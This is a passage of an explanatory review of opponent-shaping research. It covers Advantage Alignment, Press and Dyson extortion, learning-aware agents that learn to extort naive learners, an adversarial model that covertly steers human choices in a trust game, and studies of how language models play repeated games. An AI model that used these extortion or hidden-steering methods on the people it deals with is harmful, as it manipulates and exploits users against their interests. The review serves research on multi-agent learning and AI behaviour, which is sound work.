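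2. Under the softmax assumption, the opponent will do so if that action becomes more valuable to it.
3. The action becomes more valuable if the agent follows it, in a later round t, with something that benefits the opponent (A₂ is positive).
4. The agent's action in round t should therefore get extra credit equal to its A₂ multiplied by A₁ from round k, added up over all the earlier rounds.

The result is a new advantage, which replaces A₁ in an ordinary learning algorithm:

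A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏA₁(k), summed over all rounds k before t.

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives more weight to recent rounds. The rule needs no second derivatives and no access to the opponent's parameters.

Suppose β and γ are both 1, and Carol considers a generous act that lowers her payoff by 1 and raises Dave's by 3, so A₁ = −1 and A₂ = 3. Ordinary learning would discourage this act because A₁ is negative. If Carol's past advantages add up to +2, the new advantage is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, so training reinforces the act. If they add up to −2, the new advantage is −1 − 3 × 2 = −7, so training discourages the act much more strongly than ordinary learning would. For a selfish act with the opposite effects, the signs of both new advantages are reversed.

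| Carol's act | Past sum is +2 | Past sum is −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generous (A₁ = −1, A₂ = 3) | +5 | −7 |
| Selfish (A₁ = 1, A₂ = −3) | −5 | +7 |

Carol therefore learns to be generous when things have gone well for her and to retaliate when they have gone badly. In the first round there are no earlier rounds to add up, so the extra term is zero and she learns like an ordinary learner. This fits what Duque and colleagues saw in a negotiation game, where their agents were selfish at first and gradually began to cooperate.

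With more than two players, the agent adds a similar term for each of the others. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives this version of the formula, which multiplies every other player's current advantage by the same sum of the agent's own past advantages. An agent that has done badly therefore becomes less generous to everyone, including players who treated it well.

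### Shortcuts in the derivation

Advantage Alignment's formula leaves out part of the softmax. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so making an action more valuable barely raises its probability if the opponent already takes it almost every time. LOQA therefore multiplies each past advantage by one minus the estimated probability of the opponent's action. If that probability was 90%, LOQA gives the round a weight of 0.1 instead of the full weight it gets in Advantage Alignment. In their code, Duque and colleagues also replace the discounted sum with something close to an average of past advantages, because it works better in practice.

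The derivation uses β to describe the opponent, but in practice designers tune it, as in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), which applies the rule to language models. Designers can therefore make an agent reciprocate more strongly without knowing how its opponents choose, which makes the rule easier to use. But success with a tuned β does not show that the opponents behave as the derivation assumes.

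The agent also has to estimate A₂. During training, the algorithm fits a separate model to the opponent's rewards, so it has to observe those rewards. Duque and colleagues made both players' values public in their negotiation game, since otherwise their agents would have had an unfair advantage over ordinary learners. Rewards are easy to observe in a simulation, but a company negotiating with a rival usually doesn't know what each outcome is worth to the other side.

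Duque and colleagues prove that Advantage Alignment preserves Nash equilibria. In an equilibrium, every action a player uses is equally good for that player, so all the advantages are zero and the extra term disappears. This avoids the drift that LOLA shows in the tandem game. But permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so players have to learn reciprocity before they settle there, because the extra term can't help them afterwards.

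Agents trained with the opponent-shaping rule learned something close to tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with each other without letting a permanent defector exploit them. The hardest test was a game in which seven agents harvest apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained to exploit others scores 1, the copies averaged 1.63, and the next best method averaged 0.94. Following the rules of an earlier contest, the reported result is from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

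Lee and colleagues left Advantage Alignment and LOQA out of their tournament because neither passed their reproduction tests, so there is no independent comparison of these two methods with DUOS and SHAPER. The failed tests don't show that the original results are wrong, since small differences in code can matter a great deal in reinforcement learning.

### What each method has to know

LOLA, SOS and POLA can learn while they play the actual opponent, so they need their information during play. The other methods do at least some of their training beforehand, and several need much less information once in use.

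| Method | Assumption about the opponent | Needed in training beforehand | Needed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, SOS | Takes one naive gradient step | Nothing | Its rewards, step size and parameters; LOLA can estimate the parameters from its actions |
| COLA | Shapes in a consistent way | Both players' reward functions | Both players' parameters |
| POLA | Improves its reward while limiting changes in its behaviour | Nothing | Its rewards, and its policy or an estimate from its actions |
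| LOQA, Advantage Alignment | Maximises its reward and chooses by softmax | Its actions and rewards | Past play; also its rewards if the agent keeps learning |
| M-FOS | Learns like the opponents in training | Many complete periods of learning by opponents | Its policy, or the course of play and both players' rewards |
| SHAPER, COALA-PG | Learns like the opponents in training | Many complete periods of learning by opponents | The agent's own experience |
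| DUOS | Learns like the opponents in training | Many complete periods of learning, including the opponents' policies | Its actions and the agent's own payoffs |

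## When one learner can steer the other

The same shaping method can lead to cooperation with one opponent and exploitation of another. The clearest form of exploitation is extortion in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Extortion works only on a victim who responds to incentives. Two agents that have learned extortion can end up cooperating with each other, but this depends on who else they train with. People often refuse to give in to extortion, although researchers have steered people's choices in less obvious ways.

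### How extortion works

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can fix the relationship between the two players' scores, whatever the other player does. Suppose Carol and Dave play with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Mutual defection gives each of them 1, and Carol wants her gain above that level to be three times Dave's:

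(Carol's average − 1) = 3 × (Dave's average − 1).

The 3 is the extortion factor. Carol can enforce this relationship just by choosing the right probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round.

| Previous round | (Carol's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Dave's payoff − 1) | Carol's probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | −4 | 22/26 |
| Only Dave defected | −13 | 13/26 |
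| Only Carol defected | +7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson's proof uses determinants, but there is a simpler way to see why this works. If Carol has just cooperated, her probability of cooperating starts at 1 and falls to 22/26 or 13/26, a change of −4/26 or −13/26. If she has just defected, it starts at 0 and either rises by 7/26 or stays at 0. The expected change is always the number in the middle column divided by 26. Over a long game, the rises and falls in her cooperation must cancel out, so the middle column must average zero, which is the relationship Carol wants.

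If Dave always cooperates, Carol cooperates in 7 out of 11 rounds, and Dave averages about 1.91 to Carol's 3.73. If Dave always defects, Carol soon stops cooperating too, and both get 1. Dave therefore does best by always cooperating, even though Carol takes most of the gain. Remembering more of the game doesn't help him. Press and Dyson prove that against an opponent who looks back only one round, any strategy with a longer memory earns the same scores as some strategy with a short one.

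Carol can gain only so much by extorting Dave. With an extortion factor of 5, the best scores are 3.94 for her and 1.59 for him. As the factor grows, her score approaches 4.33 and his approaches 1, the score at which he has no reason to cooperate. A factor of 1 is fair, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce it.

### Why the victim has to respond

Carol's strategy earns her nothing extra unless Dave changes his behaviour to raise his own score. Press and Dyson call a player who does this without considering Carol's motives "evolutionary", and a naive learner fits the description. In their simulations with a factor of 5, Dave improved his score in small steps. Press and Dyson tried ten ways of choosing the steps, and Carol reached her maximum every time, though they did not prove that this always happens.

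A Dave who understands what Carol is doing might refuse to cooperate. With a factor of 3, refusing lowers his score by 0.91 points per round compared with full cooperation, and lowers hers by 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Refusal makes sense if Carol might notice and ask for less. If she has fixed her strategy and stopped paying attention, Dave loses points without changing her behavior. Being known to refuse would protect him better than being good at finding the best response, because Carol would then have no reason to try extortion.

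Against a fixed extortion strategy, Dave gets at least as much as he would from mutual defection. A shaper that keeps changing its behaviour can leave a naive learner with less than that. Lee and colleagues matched a naive learner with an agent using their learned update rule, DUOS. By the end, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the DUOS agent in only 16.4%. At those rates, the naive learner earns about 0.6 points per round, although it could have guaranteed itself 1 by always defecting. When the researchers replayed the matches with the DUOS agent's final policy fixed from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, because its incentives no longer shifted with changes in the DUOS agent's policy.

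An agent that is good at shaping others can still be exploited. Lee and colleagues repeatedly trained new opponents to exploit DUOS and then trained DUOS against them. In matching pennies, this reduced DUOS's exploitability, by their measure, from 0.376 to 0.144.

### When two agents try to extort each other

M-FOS agents discovered extortion without being programmed to use it, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) studied when extortion appears and when it gives way to cooperation. Like M-FOS agents, their learning-aware agents try to maximise their reward over a long series of episodes with the same opponent. They update only at the end of the series, while a naive opponent updates after every episode.

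The first finding was that learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even if they started out always defecting. From that starting point, the only change in strategy that helps an agent is to cooperate sometimes after it has defected against a cooperator. A naive learner that happens to cooperate then sometimes gets cooperation in return, so it learns to cooperate more often. The trained policies closely matched Press and Dyson's formula.

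When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, they became cooperative. Press and Dyson's formula helps explain why. If Carol and Dave both use an extortion factor of 3, each one's gain must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both gains are zero, so each gets 1. But either could get 1.91 by cooperating fully while the other's strategy stayed the same. Each player's extortion therefore gives the other a reason to cooperate more.

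The third finding was that, in larger groups, agents learned to cooperate when the pool mixed naive and learning-aware agents, but ended in mutual defection when all of them were learning-aware. In that case, every agent waits until the end of a long series to update, so none sees another learn. An agent therefore can't learn from experience that rewarding cooperation would make others cooperate more, and it has no advantage over a naive learner.

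In a mixed pool, playing against naive learners moves agents from defection towards extortion, while playing against other learning-aware agents moves them from extortion towards cooperation. Permanent mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Mutual tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium either, because a slightly different strategy teaches naive learners faster. Agents that move away from tit-for-tat for this reason still cooperate fully with each other.

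Far-sighted agents therefore needed short-sighted partners to learn cooperation. In a related result, *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports that after random disturbances to a cooperative population, agents that all learned at the same speed never recovered full cooperation in 500 simulations, while populations with mixed speeds always did. The slower learners kept rewarding cooperation while the others changed.

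Too much foresight can even be harmful. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperated when they simulated only a few of the opponent's learning steps, but not when they simulated 20. The simulated opponent starts as a copy of the real one and still behaves much like it after a few steps. After 20 steps it has become far more compliant, so each agent attempts extortion that would work on the simulated opponent but not on the real one, and both earn little.

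### Shaping with neural networks

The results so far came from simple strategies whose payoffs a computer can calculate exactly. For neural networks, Meulemans and colleagues developed a learning rule called COALA-PG, which accounts for the fact that a naive learner usually updates on a batch of games. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, each batch had 16 games, so one action in one game had only a small effect on the naive learner's update, but the update then changed how it played in all 16. A shaper that doesn't account for this gives its current episode 16 times too much weight compared with later ones, and misses most of the benefit of shaping.

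The agents trained in a mixed pool where 75% of their opponents were naive. Those using COALA-PG extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other, although they had to infer each opponent's type from its play. When the same neural network was trained with M-FOS's learning rule, which contains the weighting mistake, the learning-aware agents defected against each other.

The researchers also tested a small grid game in which two players pick apples beside a river. Apples grow faster when the river is clean, so each player would like the other to clean it. A player can also "zap" the other, which usually freezes it for five steps. COALA-PG agents got naive learners to clean more and zap less. The naive learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods, because the cleaner river produced more apples. A learner can therefore benefit from being steered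 by a selfish agent, even when the gains are unequal. When COALA-PG agents played each other, they shared the cleaning more fairly than agents trained by the other methods.

### Varied partners instead of a built-in learner

Mixed pools still require designers to build some agents as naive learners and others as learning-aware ones. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed this division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents were sequence models, which take the whole history of a game as input and can adapt to an opponent during the game without changing their parameters, an ability known as in-context learning.

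Each game was an iterated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. An agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple players. Each simple player had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Some of these players rewarded cooperation and others didn't. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they had, so to do well an agent had to test its opponent and adjust.

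Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. A2C is a standard form of reinforcement learning with no shaping built in. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI) is a new method in which a model learns to predict the game, simulates the next 15 rounds and favours actions that lead to higher rewards. With both methods, learning agents cooperated with each other, but they defected against each other if the researchers removed the random players or told agents at the start of each game whom they were facing.

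The researchers then tested their explanation for this in three steps, using PPI agents.

1. They trained an agent only against the random players. It learned to identify an opponent's strategy and switch to the best response within a single game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, because the frozen agent's habit of adapting meant that it would give in.
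3. They trained two of the extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during games, and further training strengthened the change.

A single agent thus plays both roles that earlier methods separated. It is a naive learner during a game, when it adapts to its opponent, and a shaper over the course of training. If the agent is told who its opponent is, it doesn't need to adapt, so the opponent has no adaptation to shape.

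Cooperation in this experiment came from agents being open to exploitation, which makes it somewhat fragile. Knowing whom they were dealing with was enough to make agents defect again, and companies and their software often have that knowledge. A2C was also less reliable than PPI in the third step, where some pairs moved towards cooperation and then fell back into defection. The method makes no assumption about the opponent's learning rule, but designers still have to choose a suitable range of training partners. Weis and colleagues also tested only one game.

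### People who refuse to give in

Unlike Press and Dyson's evolutionary player, people punish extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched people with either an extortioner or a generous partner. The extortioners outscored all their human opponents but earned less than the generous partners did. People refused to cooperate fully with the extortioners, which lowered their own earnings and lowered the extortioners' even more.

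Refusal doesn't always make an extortioner back down. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some players could earn a €10 bonus for outscoring their partners. Their partners often defected in protest, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. The bonus made extortion worthwhile, since without it they would have earned less than generous players.

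Extortion can also be profitable when one side has more power. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes groups in which the more powerful player could replace a partner. Players who used extortion earned 27.1 cents, and their partners earned 16.1. When powerful players didn't use extortion, they and their partners each earned 22.1 cents. The researchers identified extortioners from how they played, so these players may have differed from the other powerful players in other ways. Still, the result makes sense, because a partner's refusal is less of a threat when the powerful player can replace them.

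D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people succeeded at extortion only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts ended cooperation. An AI system that tried open extortion on people might therefore do badly, unless it had the power to replace them or something to gain from winning.

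### Steering people through a model of their choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested a less visible kind of influence. They wanted to use reinforcement learning to train an "adversary" to steer people's choices, but this takes far more practice than human volunteers can provide. So they built a model to stand in for the volunteers, using a method from *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019).

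1. People performed a task under ordinary conditions, with no adversary.
2. A small recurrent neural network learned to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards.
3. The researchers froze this network and trained the adversary against it.
4. New volunteers performed the task with the adversary in control.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. The adversary's goal was to get them to choose a particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It put rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square. The 157 volunteers chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the surrogate.

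The adversary's success depended on having the right model of the learner. The researchers trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each option from experience. That adversary got a Q-learner to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but got the human surrogate to do so only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained for humans reached only 55.2% against a Q-learner.

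In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary raised the average number of errors in 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7. This is a small effect, but the adversary could choose only when the rare symbols appeared, and it received no information about the individual.

The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor received 20 units and decided how many to send to a trustee, played by the adversary. The researchers tripled that amount, and the trustee chose how much to send back. The researchers trained a selfish adversary to earn as much as possible, and a fair one to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible.

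The selfish adversary began with generous repayments to win the investor's trust, then cut them sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the fair adversary or a trustee that chose its repayments at random. Of the three, the fair adversary produced the smallest gap between the two players' earnings. If the investor sent 10 units, for example, the fair adversary would receive 30 and return about 10, leaving each player with about 20.

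The fair adversary also steered people. If an investor sends fewer than 5 units, the trustee receives less than 15 while the investor keeps more than 15, so no repayment can equalise their earnings in that round. The adversary therefore repaid generously in the early rounds to encourage larger investments. The two adversaries used the same training method and the same model of human behaviour, and differed only in their goal.

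### What this implies for AI systems that deal with people

The experiments show that an AI system can learn to steer people from records of their ordinary behaviour, without a theory of how they learn and without practising on them. A company that runs an app with millions of users has far more of these records than Dezfouli and colleagues had, and it often controls what users see and which rewards they get. This puts it close to the adversary's position in the first task.

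Conversation is much further from what the researchers tested. Their volunteers chose between a few buttons for 40 US cents, plus a cent for each reward or unit earned in two of the tasks. People making a serious decision can take their time, ask a friend or go elsewhere. The surrogate is also least reliable where the adversary most relies on it, because it learned from ordinary behaviour and an adversary may push people into situations that the data do not cover. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to limit this problem, but it would probably be worse in open-ended dialogue, where a person can say almost anything.

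The volunteers also had little time to adapt. The adversary's strategy was complete before they met it, and in the trust game they had only ten rounds to understand it. The experiments do not show whether people would work out the strategy after weeks of contact, or whether an adversary that kept learning would still be able to steer them.

The extortion experiments suggest that people resist when they can see they are getting a bad deal. In the first of Dezfouli and colleagues' tasks, participants could not see this because the rewards they missed were hidden. In the trust game, the selfish adversary's early repayments looked like cooperation. People may therefore be hard to extort openly but easier to steer when the other side controls what they can observe.

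## Language models in repeated games

Most shaping experiments used small neural networks trained from scratch. A language model, by contrast, has already been trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma and starts with its own habits of play. Researchers have measured these habits in repeated games, and two groups have trained language models with opponent shaping. Without shaping, language models often follow fixed rules where people would adapt, and the rules vary between companies and between versions of the same model. In simple two-player games, shaping has trained small language models to exploit a learning opponent, and also to cooperate without being exploited.

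### Rock-paper-scissors against people and bots

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested six language models in two experiments that other researchers had designed for people. Three were general chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3) and three were reasoning models (o1, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1), which work through a problem at length before they answer.

The first experiment used a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal prizes. A win with rock gave the winner 4 points and the loser none, any other win gave them 3 and 1, and a tie gave both players 2. In equilibrium, players choose paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Both people and models chose the three moves about equally often. This is weak evidence of poor play, because the instructions did not state the exact prizes, so players had to infer them from the results.

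Matches against two simple bots were more revealing. Bot A's rule was to repeat its move after a win and, after a loss, to switch to the move that beats the one it had just played. Bot B's rule was to switch after a win to the move that loses to the one it had just played, and to repeat its move after a loss. Each bot followed its rule 80% of the time after wins and losses, and moved at random after ties.

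| Opponent | People's average lead in wins | Models' average lead in wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bot A | +2.0 | +4.5 |
| Bot B | +6.4 | −6.4 |

The models' results follow from their habit of downgrading after a loss, which many of them did more than 60% of the time. Suppose a model plays rock, loses to paper, and downgrades to scissors. Bot A will probably repeat paper, so the model wins. Bot B will probably switch from paper to rock, so the model loses again. If the model then downgrades from scissors to paper, Bot B will probably have switched to scissors, and the model loses a third time. The models' lead over Bot A therefore probably comes more from their habit happening to beat the bot's than from any insight into the bot. People did adapt to Bot B, becoming over 20 percentage points more likely to repeat a winning move, which works because that bot tends to repeat a losing one.

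Even the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost to Bot B, finishing about 20 wins behind over 50 rounds, the worst result of the six models. Claude 3.7 was the only model to finish ahead of both bots, and it led Bot B by less than one win on average. Each pairing played only three matches, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

Of the three meanings of "rational", this result mainly concerns updating beliefs, since 50 rounds gave the models plenty of evidence about their opponent. But we can't tell from the moves alone whether a model missed the pattern or saw it and failed to work out the best response. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a case where the second problem seems more likely. GPT-4 did badly in a game where two players want to meet but prefer different places. People usually take turns, but GPT-4 insisted on its own preference in every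 round. The researchers saw a gap between predicting a partner's move and acting on the prediction, and tried to close it by having the model predict its partner's move before choosing its own.

### One game described in two ways

The second experiment by Zheng and colleagues was a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 65 points for mutual cooperation and 35 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 100 and the other player 10. The instructions for each match gave either a fixed number of rounds or a probability δ that the match would continue after each round. A match with δ = 0 always ends after one round, so it is the same game as a match with a fixed length of one.

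| Player | Cooperation with one fixed round | Cooperation with δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10.3% | 9.2% |
| Claude 3.5 | 37.5% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 | 25.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| o1 | 0% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% |

People treated the two descriptions alike. Claude 3.5 cooperated in every match when the instructions mentioned a chance of continuing, even though they set that chance at zero. Each model made about 32 choices under each description, so a single choice accounts for about three percentage points, but Claude 3.5's gap is far too large to be luck. This is a failure to have consistent goals, because an agent that cared only about the payoffs, whether its own or both players', would have no reason to choose differently under the two descriptions.

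The longer matches test whether players respond to the prospect of future rounds. Defecting against a steady cooperator gains 35 points at once and costs 30 in each later round if the other player then defects for good. Cooperation throughout can therefore be an equilibrium only if

35 ≤ 30 · δ/(1 − δ),

which requires δ to be at least about 0.54. When δ rose from 0.5 to 0.75, people's cooperation went up from 27.4% to 37.6%. The models' average barely changed, at 38.4% and then 37.8%.

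At δ = 0.75, Claude 3.5 cooperated in 98.7% of rounds, even though the pool included o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which almost always defected. Claude can't have retaliated much, so defection was the best response to it. But o1 and DeepSeek-R1 would have lost a lot by defecting against a partner willing to reciprocate cooperation.

Small models can be sensitive to the letters that stand for the moves. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* measured this for gemma-2-2b-it, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. When "I" meant cooperate and "X" meant defect, the model had a 12% probability of cooperating in the first round. With "N" and "Y", the probability was 68%. In another test, listing the two actions in the opposite order made both players cooperate in nearly every round at the start of training.

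Whether a model's behaviour counts as irrational also depends on the information it has about the game. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 89% to 95% over as many as 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. An earlier version of the paper said the players knew the maximum length, but the models had not been told it. Theory prescribes defection throughout when players know the maximum length, but conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium when they don't know the last round, so the models' cooperation no longer shows a failure to play optimally.

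### How newer models cooperate

The six models in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* are now old. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, most repeated for 5 to 20 rounds. The models played similarly in games of competition and coordination, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. The table shows three of the models.

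| Model | Overall cooperation | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | In the final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | below 2.7% |

The overall cooperation rates don't rank the models fairly, because the models faced different partners. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and seven other leading models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, usually once each. The 16 smaller models, including GPT-5 Nano, also played each other. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more often if its partners do, so part of the gap could come from the partners. It is more informative to compare how often each model cooperated after its partner cooperated and after its partner defected. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro reciprocate,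 while GPT-5 Nano hardly responds to its partner's moves. Llama 3.3 70B did the reverse of reciprocating, cooperating 14.3% of the time after cooperation and 22.2% after defection, so a partner could get slightly more cooperation from it by defecting.

Affonso describes the Gemini 3 models as holding grudges, meaning that they retaliate permanently after one defection. The data don't establish this, because tit-for-tat also never cooperates immediately after a defection, but it resumes cooperating once the partner does. Distinguishing the two strategies would require looking at what a model does several rounds after a single defection.

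Cooperation rates also change between model versions. Among the smaller models, where the comparison is fairer, the rate fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so not all of OpenAI's newer models cooperate as rarely as GPT-5 Nano. In opponent shaping, a prediction of how one model will respond may therefore fail for its successor.

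The final round shows how hard it can be to tell poor play from different goals. The models knew which round was last, so a player who cared only about its own points should have defected there, as Gemini 3 Pro did every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more than half the time. It might have failed to reason about the end of the game, or it might care about its partner's points too, in which case cooperating could be optimal by its own standards.

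Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, offer a definition that keeps these explanations apart. They first fix a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and then measure

(expected utility of the best available strategy) − (expected utility of the model's actual strategy).

A gap above zero means that the model falls short by the standard of that function, even if the function is a poor one. Qian and He applied this measure to mathematics, programming and chat, not to games. In a game, the designer would have to specify whether the function includes the partner's payoff before calling the last-round cooperation irrational. Even then, the gap would not distinguish irrationality from a lack of ability. On mathematics problems, Qian and He set the best possible score at 1, so a model that finds a problem too hard counts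 as irrational.

### Whether reasoning models adapt to a partner

Bot B had defeated most of the earlier reasoning models. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested newer reasoning models in 20-round prisoner's dilemmas. They told Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 that the partner was a person from an online pool, but it was a script that played either an extortionate or a generous strategy. The researchers also gave each partner a good, bad or unknown reputation and a face that showed emotions after each round.

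All three models adapted to their partners, cooperating in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and 17.7% with extortioners. Reputation had a smaller effect, with 61.9% cooperation when the partner's reputation was good and 41.5% when it was bad. Reputation was unrelated to the partner's script in this experiment, but the models had no information showing this, so it was reasonable to rely on reputation in the first few rounds. All three later corrected for misleading reputations, though GPT-5.2 was slower to start cooperating with generous partners who had a bad one. Of the older models in the study, GPT-4o was the least able to correct for a misleading reputation. This is evidence that newer models update their beliefs better, at least when the partner's pattern is simple.

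To check whether the models understood the payoffs, de Melo and colleagues also used the harmony game, where cooperating is best whatever the partner does. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time. GPT-4o sometimes defected because its partner had, as though it were still in a prisoner's dilemma. The three reasoning models always cooperated. They still did better than the older models when the researchers reduced their reasoning, so other changes in training probably contributed too.

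The models adapted to their partners but did not always play optimally. Against a fixed extortioner, full cooperation earns the most points over a long game, but the models, like people, mostly didn't cooperate fully. They believed the partner was a person, who might have given in if they held out. Because the scripts never changed, the experiment can't show whether holding out would have worked on a person.

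In the last round with a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. According to the paper's description, Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but the paper's more detailed results show a few defections. Of the three, GPT-5.2 came closest to the best response to a generous script, which is to cooperate until the last round and then defect for the extra points. It is also the easiest to anticipate, so a partner who knew they were facing it could defect one round earlier.

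Other results suggest that this adaptability depends on having a stable partner. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defected in one-off dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Repeating the game encouraged cooperation, but much less when partners changed. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated more with a fixed partner than with changing ones, while the open models cooperated slightly less. Falcon, Gemma and Qwen made the same choice almost every time.

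### Messages and lessons in groups of four

Most of these experiments had two players and no conversation. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) studied groups of four in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*. The groups played a stag hunt, in which players get the most if they all hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it without enough help gets little. Hunting a hare is safer but yields less. With four different models, cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% when each could first send the others a single word.

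A stag hunt gives players little reason to lie, since everyone prefers the same outcome. Messages were less helpful in a public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot and can spend points to punish each other. When the game multiplied contributions by 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5 because players who signalled that they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the multiplier was 4, players who could send messages contributed everything, and payoffs rose from 457.9 to 480.0. However, if four players share the pot equally, as in the standard game, a multiplier of 4 returns each player's full contribution, so players lose nothing by contributing and there is no longer a dilemma.

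Madmoun and Lahlou also tried to teach cooperation by having the models play a series of easier games first. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 summarized the strategic lessons, and the researchers added the summary to the players' instructions. The series began with very short prisoner's dilemmas, where defection makes sense. In the final ten-round public goods game, models given these lessons earned 153.6 points on average, compared with 211.7 for models that had played no earlier games. Models that had played the same series but received vague advice instead of the lessons earned 251.1. Many of the models given the lessons reasoned that betrayal was inevitable, even though they had more time to build cooperation in the final game and could punish defectors.

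This is a failure to update beliefs correctly, because the models treated evidence about one game as evidence about another. It also matters for any method that lets models learn from experience without changing their parameters. What they learn depends on how someone summarises that experience, and even an accurate summary can do harm if it describes different games from the one they are playing.

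### ShapeLLM: one language model shapes another

None of the partners discussed so far changed their parameters in response to play. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi trained both players in what they describe as the first study of opponent shaping with language models. Their method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS and SHAPER to language models by putting the shaper's memory as text in its prompt.

Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it. Each chose its action by producing a single token, such as "C" or "D", and received a penalty for producing any other token. Training proceeded in trials.

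1. The players played an episode of 20 rounds in each of five parallel games.
2. The naive learner updated its parameters to raise its reward in an episode, based on those 100 rounds.
3. They repeated the first two steps until they had played five episodes.
4. The shaper updated its parameters to raise its total reward over all 500 rounds.

The naive learner received only the rules and the result of the previous round. The shaper also received a running count of each outcome since the start of the trial, such as how often both players had defected. This let it detect changes in its opponent's behaviour. As with M-FOS, giving up reward in one episode could increase its reward in a later one.

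The table gives average payoffs per round after training. In the baseline, both players were naive learners.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

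In this prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 4, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each and a lone cooperator gets nothing. The shaper's 3.96 is close to the maximum and goes well beyond extortion. An extortioner has to leave its victim with at least 1 point per round. If the victim always cooperates, the extortioner must then cooperate at least a third of the time, which limits it to

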